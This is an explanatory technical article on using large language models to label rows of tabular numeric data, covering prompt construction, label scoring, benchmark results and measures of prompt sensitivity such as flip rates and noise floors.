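# Prompt sensitivity and hallucination when a large language model labels numeric data directly

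## How a language model is made to label a row of numbers

Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of categories based on measurements of it. A hospital might use a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether the patient has heart disease, and a bank might use a loan file to predict whether the borrower will repay. The measurements usually sit in a table, where each *row* is one case and each column is a *feature*, one measured quantity. The category is the *label*. The standard tool is a classifier built for one task, such as a logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees. Its builder fits it to rows with known labels and then applies it to new ones.

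A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user can write the row out as text, ask for the label, and take the model's continuation as the answer, without training anything. A language model used this way is a *direct label predictor*, unlike one that writes code or invents features for another model to predict with.

The method has two known weaknesses. One is prompt sensitivity, meaning that the label can change when the user rewords the question, swaps the examples or reorders the features, even though the data stay the same. The other is a form of hallucination. If the user asks for a reason, the model can output one that misreports the row or has little to do with how it produced the label. Both come from the labeling procedure, so it helps to follow one row through it.

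### From table to prompt

An invented patient, aged 54, has a blood pressure of 138, a cholesterol level of 245 and a maximum heart rate of 141. Before a language model can label this row, someone has to choose which features go into the prompt. Real tables offer more to choose from. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes card transactions at Visa that have hundreds of features each. One such row takes up 600 to 1,300 tokens, which are the fragments of words and numbers that a language model's software splits its input into.

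A rule called *serialization* then turns the row into text. One such rule produces "age: 54, cholesterol: 245", and another produces "The age is 54. The cholesterol is 245." Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, also write rows as Markdown and HTML tables. The rule also sets details such as the order of the features, the units and the number of decimals. In a study of hospital patients, Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, give creatinine as a whole number and procalcitonin to two decimals, partly to keep the strings of digits short.

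Converting the row to text also turns its numbers into text. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, splits 3125 into 312 and 5, as Dou and colleagues note. This representation does not show that 3125 is slightly more than 3124.

The user then adds a description of the task and, if any are to hand, some *labelled examples*: rows shown together with their correct labels. For the invented patient, the full prompt might read:

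```
Predict from clinical measurements whether a patient has heart disease.
Answer yes or no and nothing else.

age: 61, blood pressure: 152, cholesterol: 289, maximum heart rate: 118
heart disease: yes

age: 45, blood pressure: 122, cholesterol: 204, maximum heart rate: 168
heart disease: no

age: 54, blood pressure: 138, cholesterol: 245, maximum heart rate: 141
heart disease:
```

This is *few-shot* prompting, with two labelled examples. Without them, the prompt is *zero-shot* and contains only the task description, the feature names and the patient's values. When the examples help, the process is called *in-context learning*. The model learns the task from the prompt, and its weights (the internal numbers set during training) don't change.

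Prompts used in practice have the same structure. The sepsis prompt that Bigan and Dufour print begins with an instruction to classify the patient as surviving or dying. It then lists ten earlier patients, one of whom died, with 20 features for each. The last entry is a 79-year-old man whose outcome is left blank. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the ten patients are sent again with every new case.

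Network security supplies an example with more than two labels. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, want to sort network flows, each a statistical record of the traffic between two machines. Their system looks up the five most similar flows in a store of 2,000 labelled ones and uses those as the examples. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small and by now old open model, receives a prompt with these parts:

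| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | "You are a network intrusion detection expert." |
| Labelled examples | Five retrieved flows, each ending in its label |
| Row: connection | Protocol, source port, destination port |
| Row: volume | Packets and bytes in each direction; bytes and packets per second |
| Row: timing and packet size | Duration; mean gap between packets; smallest, largest and variance of packet size |
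| Row: control flags | SYN, ACK, PSH and FIN |
| Allowed labels | Benign, or one of nine kinds of hostile traffic: Analysis, Backdoor, DoS, Exploits, Fuzzers, Generic, Reconnaissance, Shellcode, Worms |
| Output rule | "Reply with the label only, nothing else." |

The row is a string of pairs such as "Duration=0.0000, Protocol=0". Apurba and colleagues report 17 features, but the row they print has 18. Either way, the row includes fewer than a quarter of the 83 statistics that their software measures for each flow.

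### Getting a label out

The network computes a number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to follow "heart disease:". Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. There are two ways to get a label from these probabilities.

One way to get a label is *generation*, in which the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. A parser then has to match the reply to one of the permitted labels. Apurba and colleagues search the reply for the name of a valid label, ignoring capitals, and take the first they find. If there is none, they count the flow as unknown, which happened for 14 percent of flows in a test on 200. This rule can also mislabel a flow. One of the ten labels is "Analysis", so a reply that began "Based on my analysis, this is DoS" would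 be recorded as Analysis. In Bigan and Dufour's study, however, every reply was exactly one of the two permitted words.

The other way is *label scoring*. Here nobody waits for a reply. The user fixes the candidate labels in advance, reads off the logits of those candidates, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. With logits $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the score for heart disease is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

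which is the formula Dou and colleagues use for labels 0 and 1. Log-probabilities can take the place of logits, because the two differ by a constant that cancels. If a label runs to several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over those tokens.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a log-probability of −1.2 and "no" one of −0.6. The probabilities are then about 0.30 and 0.55, and the remaining 0.15 belongs to continuations that are not labels. The formula gives a score of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.55), or about 0.35. Bigan and Dufour instead let the model generate a label, take the probability P of that label, and assign 1 − P to the other one. In this example, their method gives heart disease a score of 0.45. Both methods give the label "no", but their scores differ by about 0.10 because the software calculates them differently. In Bigan and Dufour's data the difference would rarely be noticeable, since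 the raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1.

Some commercial interfaces do not expose the log-probabilities. A user who wants a graded score can then ask the model to write one. Dou and colleagues had models from the major companies write a number from 1 to 1000 for each transaction. Such scores are coarse. Over 10,000 transactions, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra produced 266 different values, and Claude-sonnet-4, an older Anthropic model, produced fewer than 50.

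Grushina and colleagues compared generation with label scoring on 32 datasets and four open-weight models. They measured AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Zero-shot, generation | Zero-shot, label scoring | 64 examples, generation | 64 examples, label scoring |
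|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.623 | 0.532 | 0.696 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.789 | 0.776 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.668 | 0.655 | 0.751 | 0.746 |

The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights. With no examples, label scoring lowers AUC by 0.09 for the smallest model, 0.045 for the 8-billion model, and very little for the 14-billion model. With 64 examples, only the smallest model still loses much. Scoring was also about 4.5 times faster when there were no examples. Grushina and colleagues conclude that scoring loses almost no accuracy except in the smallest models. That seems to understate the 8-billion model's loss a little, since 0.045 is larger than many published differences between methods.

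### Why people skip the classifier

Researchers usually use a language model to label rows of numbers because they have few labeled examples. A mid-stage (phase II) drug trial typically has fewer than 50 patients, and a hospital treating a rare disease may have just as few. A conventional classifier fitted to so few rows tends to learn chance patterns in the sample.

A language model starts with some medical knowledge, because its training text included a good deal of medicine. Bigan and Dufour tested how much this helps on three tasks: predicting death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of an acute leukemia. All three datasets appeared after the training data for the two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, was collected. Bigan and Dufour compared these models with three conventional methods and two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN and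 TabICL, which are neural networks pre-trained to predict from tables instead of text.

With 10 patients to learn from, the language models ranked new patients about as well as the other methods did with 50. This advantage disappeared when Bigan and Dufour replaced the feature names with codes, rescaled the values and removed every mention of medicine. It therefore came from what the models had already learned about disease, not from patterns in the ten rows. The study used only three datasets, and Bigan and Dufour both work for TinyPred, a company with an interest in prediction from small samples, but the loss of the advantage is hard to explain in any other way.

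Prompting is also more convenient than fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on the task. Fine-tuning requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, and ten patients are too few to choose them well. A prompt involves no fitting, and a user can predict a different outcome by editing a sentence.

The argument is much weaker where labels are plentiful. Dou and colleagues asked current models, without giving them any examples, to pick out a rare kind of transaction that Visa does not disclose. Newer generations did better than older ones, and GPT-6-Astra did best, with an average score of 0.26 for the rare transactions against 0.09 for the others. Yet at the rate of false alarms that Visa tolerates, none of these models caught any of the rare transactions. The same team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model by comparison, on billions of labelled transactions. On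 a larger test set it caught 38.3 percent, slightly more than the 37.5 percent caught by Visa's production system. A language model can evidently classify rows well when it is trained on labels, but it does much worse without them.

The intrusion-detection system shows a similar gap with a weaker model. On an identical set of about 500 flows, Apurba and colleagues measured a macro-averaged F1 of 0.27 for their Mistral pipeline and 0.68 for XGBoost, a standard tree ensemble. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found; macro-averaging gives each of the ten classes equal weight.)

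### Origins in LIFT and TabLLM

The current approach goes back to two methods from 2022. In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) converted each row into a sentence of the form "if these are the values of x1, x2 and so on, what is y?" They fine-tuned GPT-3 and GPT-J on these sentences and parsed the models' replies, counting any reply that matched no class as an error. The fine-tuned models were competitive with ordinary classifiers on many small tables, which surprised people because the models had been built for prose and their architecture was unchanged.

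LIFT depended on fine-tuning. Dinh and colleagues also tried putting the examples in the prompt, but this worked poorly with the models of 2022. On a breast-cancer table, GPT-3 with 35 examples labelled 62 percent of rows correctly, while always answering with the more common class would have scored 71 percent.

In *TabLLM*, the second method, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023) distinguished the serialization from the task prompt, a distinction later work has kept. They write the model's input as the pair (serialize(F, **x**), p), where F is the feature names, **x** is the values in the row and p is the question. To read the label, they score each permitted answer, such as "Yes" or "No", by dividing its probability by the total for all permitted answers. They also compared several serializations and scrambled the names and values to see what the model relied on.

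Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used T0, a model with 11 billion weights. Without any labelled data, it reached an AUC of 0.84 on a table of personal incomes and 0.82 on one of car ratings. On a table of heart patients much like the invented one above, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. They suspect this is because the dataset includes only patients eligible for a heart procedure. The term "few-shot" can mislead readers of these older papers. In TabLLM, it means fine-tuning on a few labelled rows, and the prompt never contains any.

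### TabLens

The broadest recent test of the method is TabLens, the benchmark that Grushina and colleagues built. It has 99 datasets, each with two classes:

- 24 public tables from eight fields, including health, finance and criminal justice;
- 8 tables released after October 2024, too late for most of the tested models to have seen them in training;
- 24 tables that language models invented, together with the rules that fix their labels;
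- 35 synthetic tables of graded difficulty;
- 8 industrial tables that mix numbers with free text.

The models are GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Qwen3, and GLM-4.7 Flash. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each received between 0 and 64 labelled examples, with five separate draws of the examples.

The main result is that zero-shot prompting roughly matches TabPFN-3 Plus, a strong tabular foundation model, given 16 labelled examples. In the table that splits the results into older and newer datasets, the average AUC over all 32 real datasets is 0.722 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.693 for Qwen3-14B, 0.684 for Qwen3-8B, 0.649 for GLM-4.7 Flash and 0.605 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.732 for TabPFN-3 Plus. "Roughly matches" is therefore fair for GPT-4o-mini but overstates how well the other models did.

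The running text of the same study gives different figures for what should be the same averages, 0.712 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.753 for TabPFN-3 Plus. With these figures, the gap between the two models is 0.04 instead of 0.01.

Sixteen examples are also few for a model that learns from examples. In the table of scores by number of examples, which covers the 24 older datasets, TabPFN-3 Plus rises to 0.845 with 64 examples, compared with 0.792 for GPT-4o-mini. Scores behind the averages vary widely between datasets. Among the newer ones, GPT-4o-mini is almost perfect at telling giant stars from dwarfs (0.995) but close to chance at predicting the satisfaction of call-centre customers (0.522). On the synthetic tables, where feature names carry no meaning, zero-shot scores fall towards chance as difficulty rises.

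The scores near chance have another problem. Grushina and colleagues replace any AUC below 0.5 with one minus the AUC, so 0.42 becomes 0.58. They give the standard justification that a reliably reversed ranking still carries information, because its user can simply flip it. But the user needs labels to know that the ranking is reversed, and zero-shot prediction is meant to work without labels.

The replacement also raises the average AUC of random scores above 0.5. If a model with random scores gets 0.46 on one dataset and 0.54 on another, its true average is 0.50, but the reported average is 0.54. The 0.532 for label scoring with Qwen3-1.7B, in the comparison of reading methods, could easily be a result of this. The study's significance test checks whether a model's AUCs tend to exceed 0.5. If the test uses the AUCs after replacement, as the description implies, no dataset can count against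 the model, and random scores would pass. The comparison with TabPFN-3 Plus is less affected because its scores get the same treatment, though whichever method is closer to chance gains more.

The main finding still holds for the better models, because their averages are well above anything the replacement could produce from noise. A language model given a task description and a row of named values often ranks cases usefully without any labels.

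### What the label depends on

A conventional classifier, once fitted, is a function of the feature values:

$$\hat{y} = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_d)$$

A decision tree for heart disease may check whether cholesterol exceeds 240. It reads that number from a fixed position in the input, so the label doesn't depend on whether the hospital's spreadsheet calls the column "chol" or "serum cholesterol", or on what question the doctor had in mind. Two descriptions of the same patient get the same label because *f* receives the same list of numbers for both.

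A language model computes something else:

$$\hat{y} = g(\text{string})$$

Besides the values, the string contains the wording of the task, the feature names, their order, the number of decimals, the labelled examples and the punctuation, and the same network processes all of these together. Nothing in the construction of *g* guarantees that two strings describing the same patient will produce the same label. They may well do so, but this has to be tested by experiment. Factors outside the string can also affect the label. Dou and colleagues found that to get the same prediction each time, they also had to hold fixed the padding of the input, the software and the hardware.

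The method's strength also comes from its dependence on the string. The word "cholesterol" connects the number 245 to what the model learned about heart disease in pre-training, a connection *f* cannot use. But because the model can respond to the word, it can also respond to a change in the word. Moving "age: 54" from the front of the row to the back changes the input to *g* but not to *f*.

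## How to measure label changes that the data do not justify

To find out how much a label depends on the prompt, a researcher puts the same rows into two or more prompts and compares the labels. The comparison is difficult because accuracy can stay the same while many individual labels change, and because some labels change even when the prompt is unchanged.

The prompts should differ only in *task-irrelevant* ways, which leave the data and the question the same. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, checked this strictly by confirming that they could recover the original request, with every name and value, from each rewritten version. Reordering a patient's features passes this check, but rounding the cholesterol level fails it, even though the lost precision may be too small to matter.

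### The flip rate

The *flip rate* is the share of rows whose label changes between two prompts. For $n$ rows and prompts A and B, it is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{A} \neq \hat{y}_i^{B}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if row $i$ gets two different labels and 0 if it gets the same label twice. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so a hospital can compute a flip rate for patients whose outcomes it does not know yet.

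Suppose a model labels 100 heart patients twice, with the features in a different order the second time. It labels 80 patients correctly each time, but they are not the same 80:

| | Right with order B | Wrong with order B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with order A | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong with order A | 15 | 5 |

Changing the order altered the diagnosis for 30 patients, but accuracy stayed at 80 percent because 15 labels went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss the effect of the order.

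Accuracy does put limits on the flip rate. If the two prompts have accuracies $a_A$ and $a_B$, then

$$|a_A - a_B| \;\leq\; \text{flip rate} \;\leq\; 2 - a_A - a_B$$

The lower limit holds because accuracy cannot change unless labels do. The upper limit holds because a row that is right under both prompts has not flipped, and at least $a_A + a_B - 1$ of the rows are right under both. If both prompts are 80 percent accurate, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. If both are 95 percent accurate, it can be at most 10 percent. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, also points out that an accurate model can flip only a few of its answers. So a low flip rate on an easy table is weak evidence that the wording has no influence.

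It also helps to know which labels flipped. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which tests whether models change an answer when a user challenges it, computes separate flip rates for answers that were initially right and initially wrong. For the heart patients, 15 of the 80 right labels flipped (19 percent), as did 15 of the 20 wrong ones (75 percent). Flipping a wrong label always corrects it when there are two classes, but with three or more, the label can flip to another wrong class, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

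*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives an example from text-based health questions. The same kind of rewording changed about 19.5 percent of the answers from each of two small older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The study infers that Qwen switched more often between wrong answers. That may be right, but the same figures would also result if more of Qwen's answers had changed from wrong to right.

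Label flips also cancel out in aggregate scores on real tables. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, label 3,481 rows from ten public datasets. Shuffling the columns changed 20.4 percent of the labels but moved the macro-averaged F1 only from 52.2 to 52.5 out of 100. Their explanation is that a small change to the prompt flips only borderline rows, where the model is right about as often as it is wrong.

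### What a flip rate leaves out

A model can have a flip rate of zero and still label badly. A model that answers "no" for every patient never flips, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports F1 alongside agreement. Less extreme cases are common. Qwen3.8-27B gave 17 percent of the rows a wrong label that stayed the same under all six of Zhang and colleagues' rewrites of the table.

The flip rate also misses changes in probability that do not cross the decision threshold. If the probability of heart disease falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the label is still "yes". *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the probabilities row by row, which detected far smaller effects in simulations. This works only where the interface exposes the probabilities.

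Finally, the software that parses the reply can create flips. Zhang and colleagues count any reply that matches no permitted label as a flip. When they turned the task into a yes/no question, Llama-3.3-70B often wrote "Yes." with a capital and a full stop, and their parser rejected 55 percent of the model's replies. After they changed the parser to ignore capitalization and full stops, the flip rate was 13 percent.

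### More than two prompts

With $K$ prompts, a researcher can compute the accuracy $A_k$ under each one and report the *spread*, the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_k A_k - \min_k A_k$$

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this measure on models built for tables. Over 15 trials with shuffled columns, TabPFN's accuracy had a median spread of 2.7 points across datasets and 8 points on the worst one.

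*Flip-Flop Consistency* objects that one bad prompt can determine the whole spread, and uses the standard deviation of F1 instead. That is reasonable for describing typical behavior. But a user with no labelled rows can't tell which prompt is the bad one and may well pick it. For that user the worst case matters more, and there are two ways to define it:

$$\text{worst prompt} = \min_k A_k \qquad\qquad \text{right under every prompt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} = y_i\right]$$

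Here $y_i$ is the true label of row $i$. For the 100 heart patients, the spread is 0 and the worst prompt scores 80 percent, so neither figure reveals a problem, but the share of patients labelled correctly under both prompts is 65 percent.

Measures of bias can miss flips in the same way. *RStd* measures how much a model's ability to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question varies with that answer's position. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that a Llama model's RStd fell from 5.56 with a direct prompt to 0.81 with a version that included reasoning. The model showed much less position bias, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7 to 53.3 percent.

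To summarize agreement over several prompts without using true labels, *Flip-Flop Consistency* takes the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give row $i$ the same label:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{c} n_{i,c}\,(n_{i,c}-1)$$

$V$ is the number of prompts, and $n_{i,c}$ is the number of prompts that give row $i$ the label $c$. If four of five prompts label a patient "yes" and one says "no", then $P_i = (4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/20 = 0.6$. Averaging $P_i$ over all rows gives the model's score. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) keeps a separate flip rate for each case, so a hospital can see which patients have unstable labels.

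Some of these measures depend on the number of prompts tested. Adding a prompt can widen the spread or lower the worst case, but it can never narrow the spread or raise the worst case. The share of rows whose labels flip at least once also grows with the number of prompts. Each of the six table rewrites flipped between 12 and 20 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's labels, and 32 percent flipped under at least one of them. Studies that used different numbers of prompts therefore can't be compared on these measures.

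### The noise floor

Some labels change between runs even when the model, prompt and data stay the same. This depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. The model always picks the most probable next token at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it samples from the tokens according to their probabilities, so a patient with a 70 percent chance of "yes" will sometimes get "no". Temperature 0 removes most of this randomness, though small differences in the computation can still change the label when two tokens are almost equally probable.

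The remedy is to send the identical prompt twice and count the flips. The result is the *noise floor*, and a change to the prompt has to produce more flips than that before it counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured both:

| Model | Same prompt sent again | Columns shuffled | Flipped by at least one of six rewrites | Most that noise could explain over six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 20.4% | 31.8% | 6.2% |
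| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 17.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 20.1% | 42.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 18.5% | 39.6% | 0.0% |

The last column is $1-(1-p)^6$, where $p$ is the flip rate when resending the same prompt. It is the share of rows that would flip at least once in six tries if every flip were independent noise. The true share is lower, because noise tends to flip the same borderline rows each time.

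Noise explains very little of the results for the two open models. It could, however, account for all of GPT-6 Luna's 42.8 percent, the worst figure in the table, because Zhang and colleagues ran that model at temperature 1. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's interface to the same model, returns a probability for each permitted label instead of text. It gives exactly the same labels every time it receives the same prompt, so noise cannot explain why shuffling the columns changes 18.5 percent of them.

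*One Bias Score, Two Factors* measured how often closed models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered, and compared this with a noise floor, the rate of change when the identical question was repeated. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly exceeded its noise floor. The other models changed their answers about as often in both cases, but they may still be sensitive to order, because random sampling can hide a real effect.

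Suppose a model answers "yes" for one patient with probability $p$ under prompt A and $q$ under prompt B. Two runs of prompt A disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A run of A and a run of B disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.9$, these probabilities are 0.42 and 0.34. Switching to prompt B changes the model's behavior, but labels differ less often between the two prompts than between reruns of A.

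Rerunning both prompts fixes this. The average disagreement between reruns of the same prompt is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting it from the disagreement between the two prompts leaves $(p-q)^2$, which is zero only when the prompts are equivalent for that patient. In the example, the result is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04.

A formal test compares the two kinds of change on the same rows. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They resample the rows with replacement 1,000 times, recompute both flip rates each time, and count how often the edited prompt's rate does not exceed the baseline rate. For probabilities or predicted quantities, they run a paired *t*-test on whether the average difference between the two changes in each row exceeds zero.

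Yang and colleagues also warn that an effect larger than sampling noise does not show why an edit mattered. Swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9 percent of answers, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 percent, so the first figure does not by itself show gender bias. In a second experiment, on triage decisions, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase of similar length. These are text tasks, but the same problem applies to tables. Before attributing label changes to the meaning of a new feature name, a researcher should check whether another edit of the same size causes as many.

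### Five changes to a linear problem

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested numeric prediction on data they generated themselves, so that no model could have seen it in training. Each row has ten variables, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise:

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \varepsilon$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variables follow a normal distribution in one version of the data and an exponential distribution in the other. The problem is deliberately easy. Linear regression fitted to 4,000 rows has a mean absolute error (the average distance between prediction and truth) of 0.08, compared with about 1.5 for always guessing the average.

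GPT-4o-mini received 10, 20 or 500 labelled examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on all 4,000 rows, and then predicted the target for 1,000 test rows at temperature 0. Its error was 0.92 with ten examples of the normal data and 0.12 after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues then made five changes, one at a time:

- **Names:** "X0", "X1" and so on became "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
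- **Variable order:** they shuffled the variables, in the same way for every row.
- **Digits:** they rounded values from 15 digits to 10, which moves the correct answer by less than a billionth.
- **Format:** sentences became JSON, a notation that pairs names with values.
- **Example order:** they reversed the examples in the prompt or, for fine-tuning, changed the random seed that orders the training rows.

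Their measure is the relative change in mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{MAE}_{\text{base}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{change}}|}{\text{MAE}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

For the normally distributed data, the results were:

| Setting | Names | Variable order | Digits | Format | Example order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 26.06% | 3.46% | 1.64% | 5.70% | 34.00% |
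| 20 examples | 28.00% | 0.08% | 5.74% | 7.86% | 25.87% |
| 500 examples | 29.47% | 11.68% | 0.26% | 5.78% | 9.77% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.19% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 23.78% | 5.12% |

The exponential data produced the largest effects:

| Setting | Names | Variable order | Example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 82.06% | 1.37% | 69.19% |
| 20 examples | 39.68% | 8.64% | 32.05% |
| 500 examples | 5.76% | 10.53% | 1.95% |

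Renaming or reordering the columns hardly affects conventional methods. A linear regression does not change at all. A random forest and a neural network make some random choices during fitting, so their results can shift slightly, but their error changed by at most about 0.15 percent.

GPT-4o-mini's error started at 0.875, so a change of 82 percent means it became either 1.59 or 0.16. The formula doesn't show whether the error rose or fell, but 0.16 is hardly credible with ten examples, because it is close to what fine-tuning on 4,000 rows achieves. The error must have risen to 1.59, which is what always guessing the average gives on these data, so the ten examples were of no use with the new names.

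A relative measure can also mislead. Changing the format moved the fine-tuned model's error by 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the model with ten examples. The relative change was larger for the fine-tuned model, at 23.78 percent against 5.70 percent, only because its error was so small to begin with.

To rule out noise, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini a second time on the unchanged prompts. Predictions can differ between such runs because OpenAI's interface does not fully control how the model breaks ties between equally probable tokens. For each of the 1,000 test rows, they compared the change in the prediction between reruns with the change after the edit. In a paired *t*-test, the edit's effect was larger at the 0.001 level in all but two settings. The exceptions were renaming (p = 0.036) and rounding (p = 0.064), both with the fine-tuned model on normal data.

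The settings that passed the test include the shuffled variables with 20 examples, where the error changed by only 0.08 percent. The individual predictions had moved by more than the noise, but the gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled, as they did for the 100 heart patients. A small change in average error, like a small change in accuracy, can hide larger changes in individual predictions, so the small entries in the tables are not evidence of stable predictions. With 1,000 rows, though, a *t*-test can detect shifts too small to matter in practice.

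The study has other limits. It predicts a quantity, so a change in a prediction may not change a label, as when a prediction moves from 3.1 to 3.4 and the classes divide at 5. The GPT-4o-mini figures come from one fixed set of training and test data for each distribution, so the 82 percent may depend heavily on the particular ten examples, which are barely enough to determine ten weights. When Liu and colleagues repeated the exponential experiment on Llama-3-8B, renaming changed the error by 2.8 percent with ten examples, and no alteration of any kind changed it by more than 10 percent. Reruns of that model gave identical predictions, so these smaller effects are real, but they suggest that 82 percent is an extreme case.

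Both language models are also small and date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment on 2026 models, using real tables and class labels. Their flip rates for shuffled columns were all between 15 and 21 percent, which shows that newer models still have the problem. But they did not test renaming columns, which had the largest effect in Liu and colleagues' tables.

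## Effects of task wording, feature names and number format

Most of a prompt is text around the numbers: a question, perhaps a description of the task, names for the features and labels, and a layout. Some edits to this text leave the question as it was. Others look just as harmless but remove information or ask something different, and a label that changes after such an edit may be a correct response to different evidence. For the heart patient, the two kinds of edit might be:

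| Part of the prompt | What a model can infer from it | Edit that keeps the question the same | Edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What to predict | "Does this patient have heart disease?" becomes "Is heart disease present in this patient?" | It becomes "Is this patient in poor health?" |
| Task description | Where the data come from and what each label means | The same facts in other words | Deleting it |
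| Feature names | Which quantity each number measures | "X0" becomes "First_Variable" | "Cholesterol" becomes "X3" |
| Label names | What the possible answers mean | "Yes" and "no" become "present" and "absent" | They become 1 and 0, with no definition |
| Layout | Which value belongs to which name | A list becomes a Markdown table | Another model retells the row and leaves out a value |
| Number format | Size, unit and precision | 138 becomes 138.0 | 245 mg/dL becomes 6.3, with no unit |

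### The question

In 2022, Hegselmann and colleagues tested the effect of question wording by running T0, without labelled examples, on five versions of the question for each of nine tables. The standard deviation of AUC across the five versions ranged from 0.00 on a table of board-game positions to 0.04 on a table of heart patients, where the average AUC was 0.55, close to chance. They concluded that their method is not very sensitive to the prompt.

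That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. One of their rewordings replaced "Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars per year?" with "Does this person earn a lot of money?" For someone who earns 60,000 dollars, the answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second may be no. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, and higher earners should rank higher under both questions, so many of the yes and no answers could have changed while AUC stayed the same.

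Another experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues suggests that T0 made little use of the dollar amount in the question. The incomes date from 1994, and prices had risen by about 79 percent by 2021, when T0 was trained. They adjusted for inflation in the question alone (which turns 50,000 dollars into about 89,500), in the two features that contain dollar amounts alone, and in both. AUC and accuracy were the same every time. Raising only the threshold should make "yes" a less common answer, so either the changed answers cancelled out or the threshold had hardly any influence. If the threshold had hardly any influence, T0's stability was a fault, because the answer should depend on the threshold.

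A more recent explanation is that many of the prompts in sensitivity studies leave the task unclear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares minimal prompts with instruction prompts. A minimal prompt contains the text to classify but no instruction and, in the text-classification tasks, no list of labels. An instruction prompt states the task, such as determining the sentiment of a review, and lists the permitted labels. The study used ten prompts of each kind on three text-classification datasets and four multiple-choice datasets, with models of 3 to 13 billion weights.

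On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 percent across the instruction prompts. Average accuracy was only about 3 percent higher with instructions, so their main benefit on these questions was to make accuracy depend less on the wording of the prompt.

Label scoring helps to explain this. After a minimal prompt, a model may give nearly all its probability to continuations that are not labels. Suppose "yes" gets a probability of 0.003 and "no" gets 0.002. The scoring formula gives "yes" a score of 0.60, the same as if the probabilities were 0.54 and 0.36. But a small change in wording may be enough to reverse a difference of only 0.001. Pecher and colleagues found that prompts which gave the label words more probability also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.757.

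Instructions did not always help. They lowered accuracy for every model on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and two of the Llama models did worse with them on all three text-classification datasets. Pecher and colleagues conclude that instructions reduce sensitivity but do not remove it, and they test other remedies, such as adding labelled examples.

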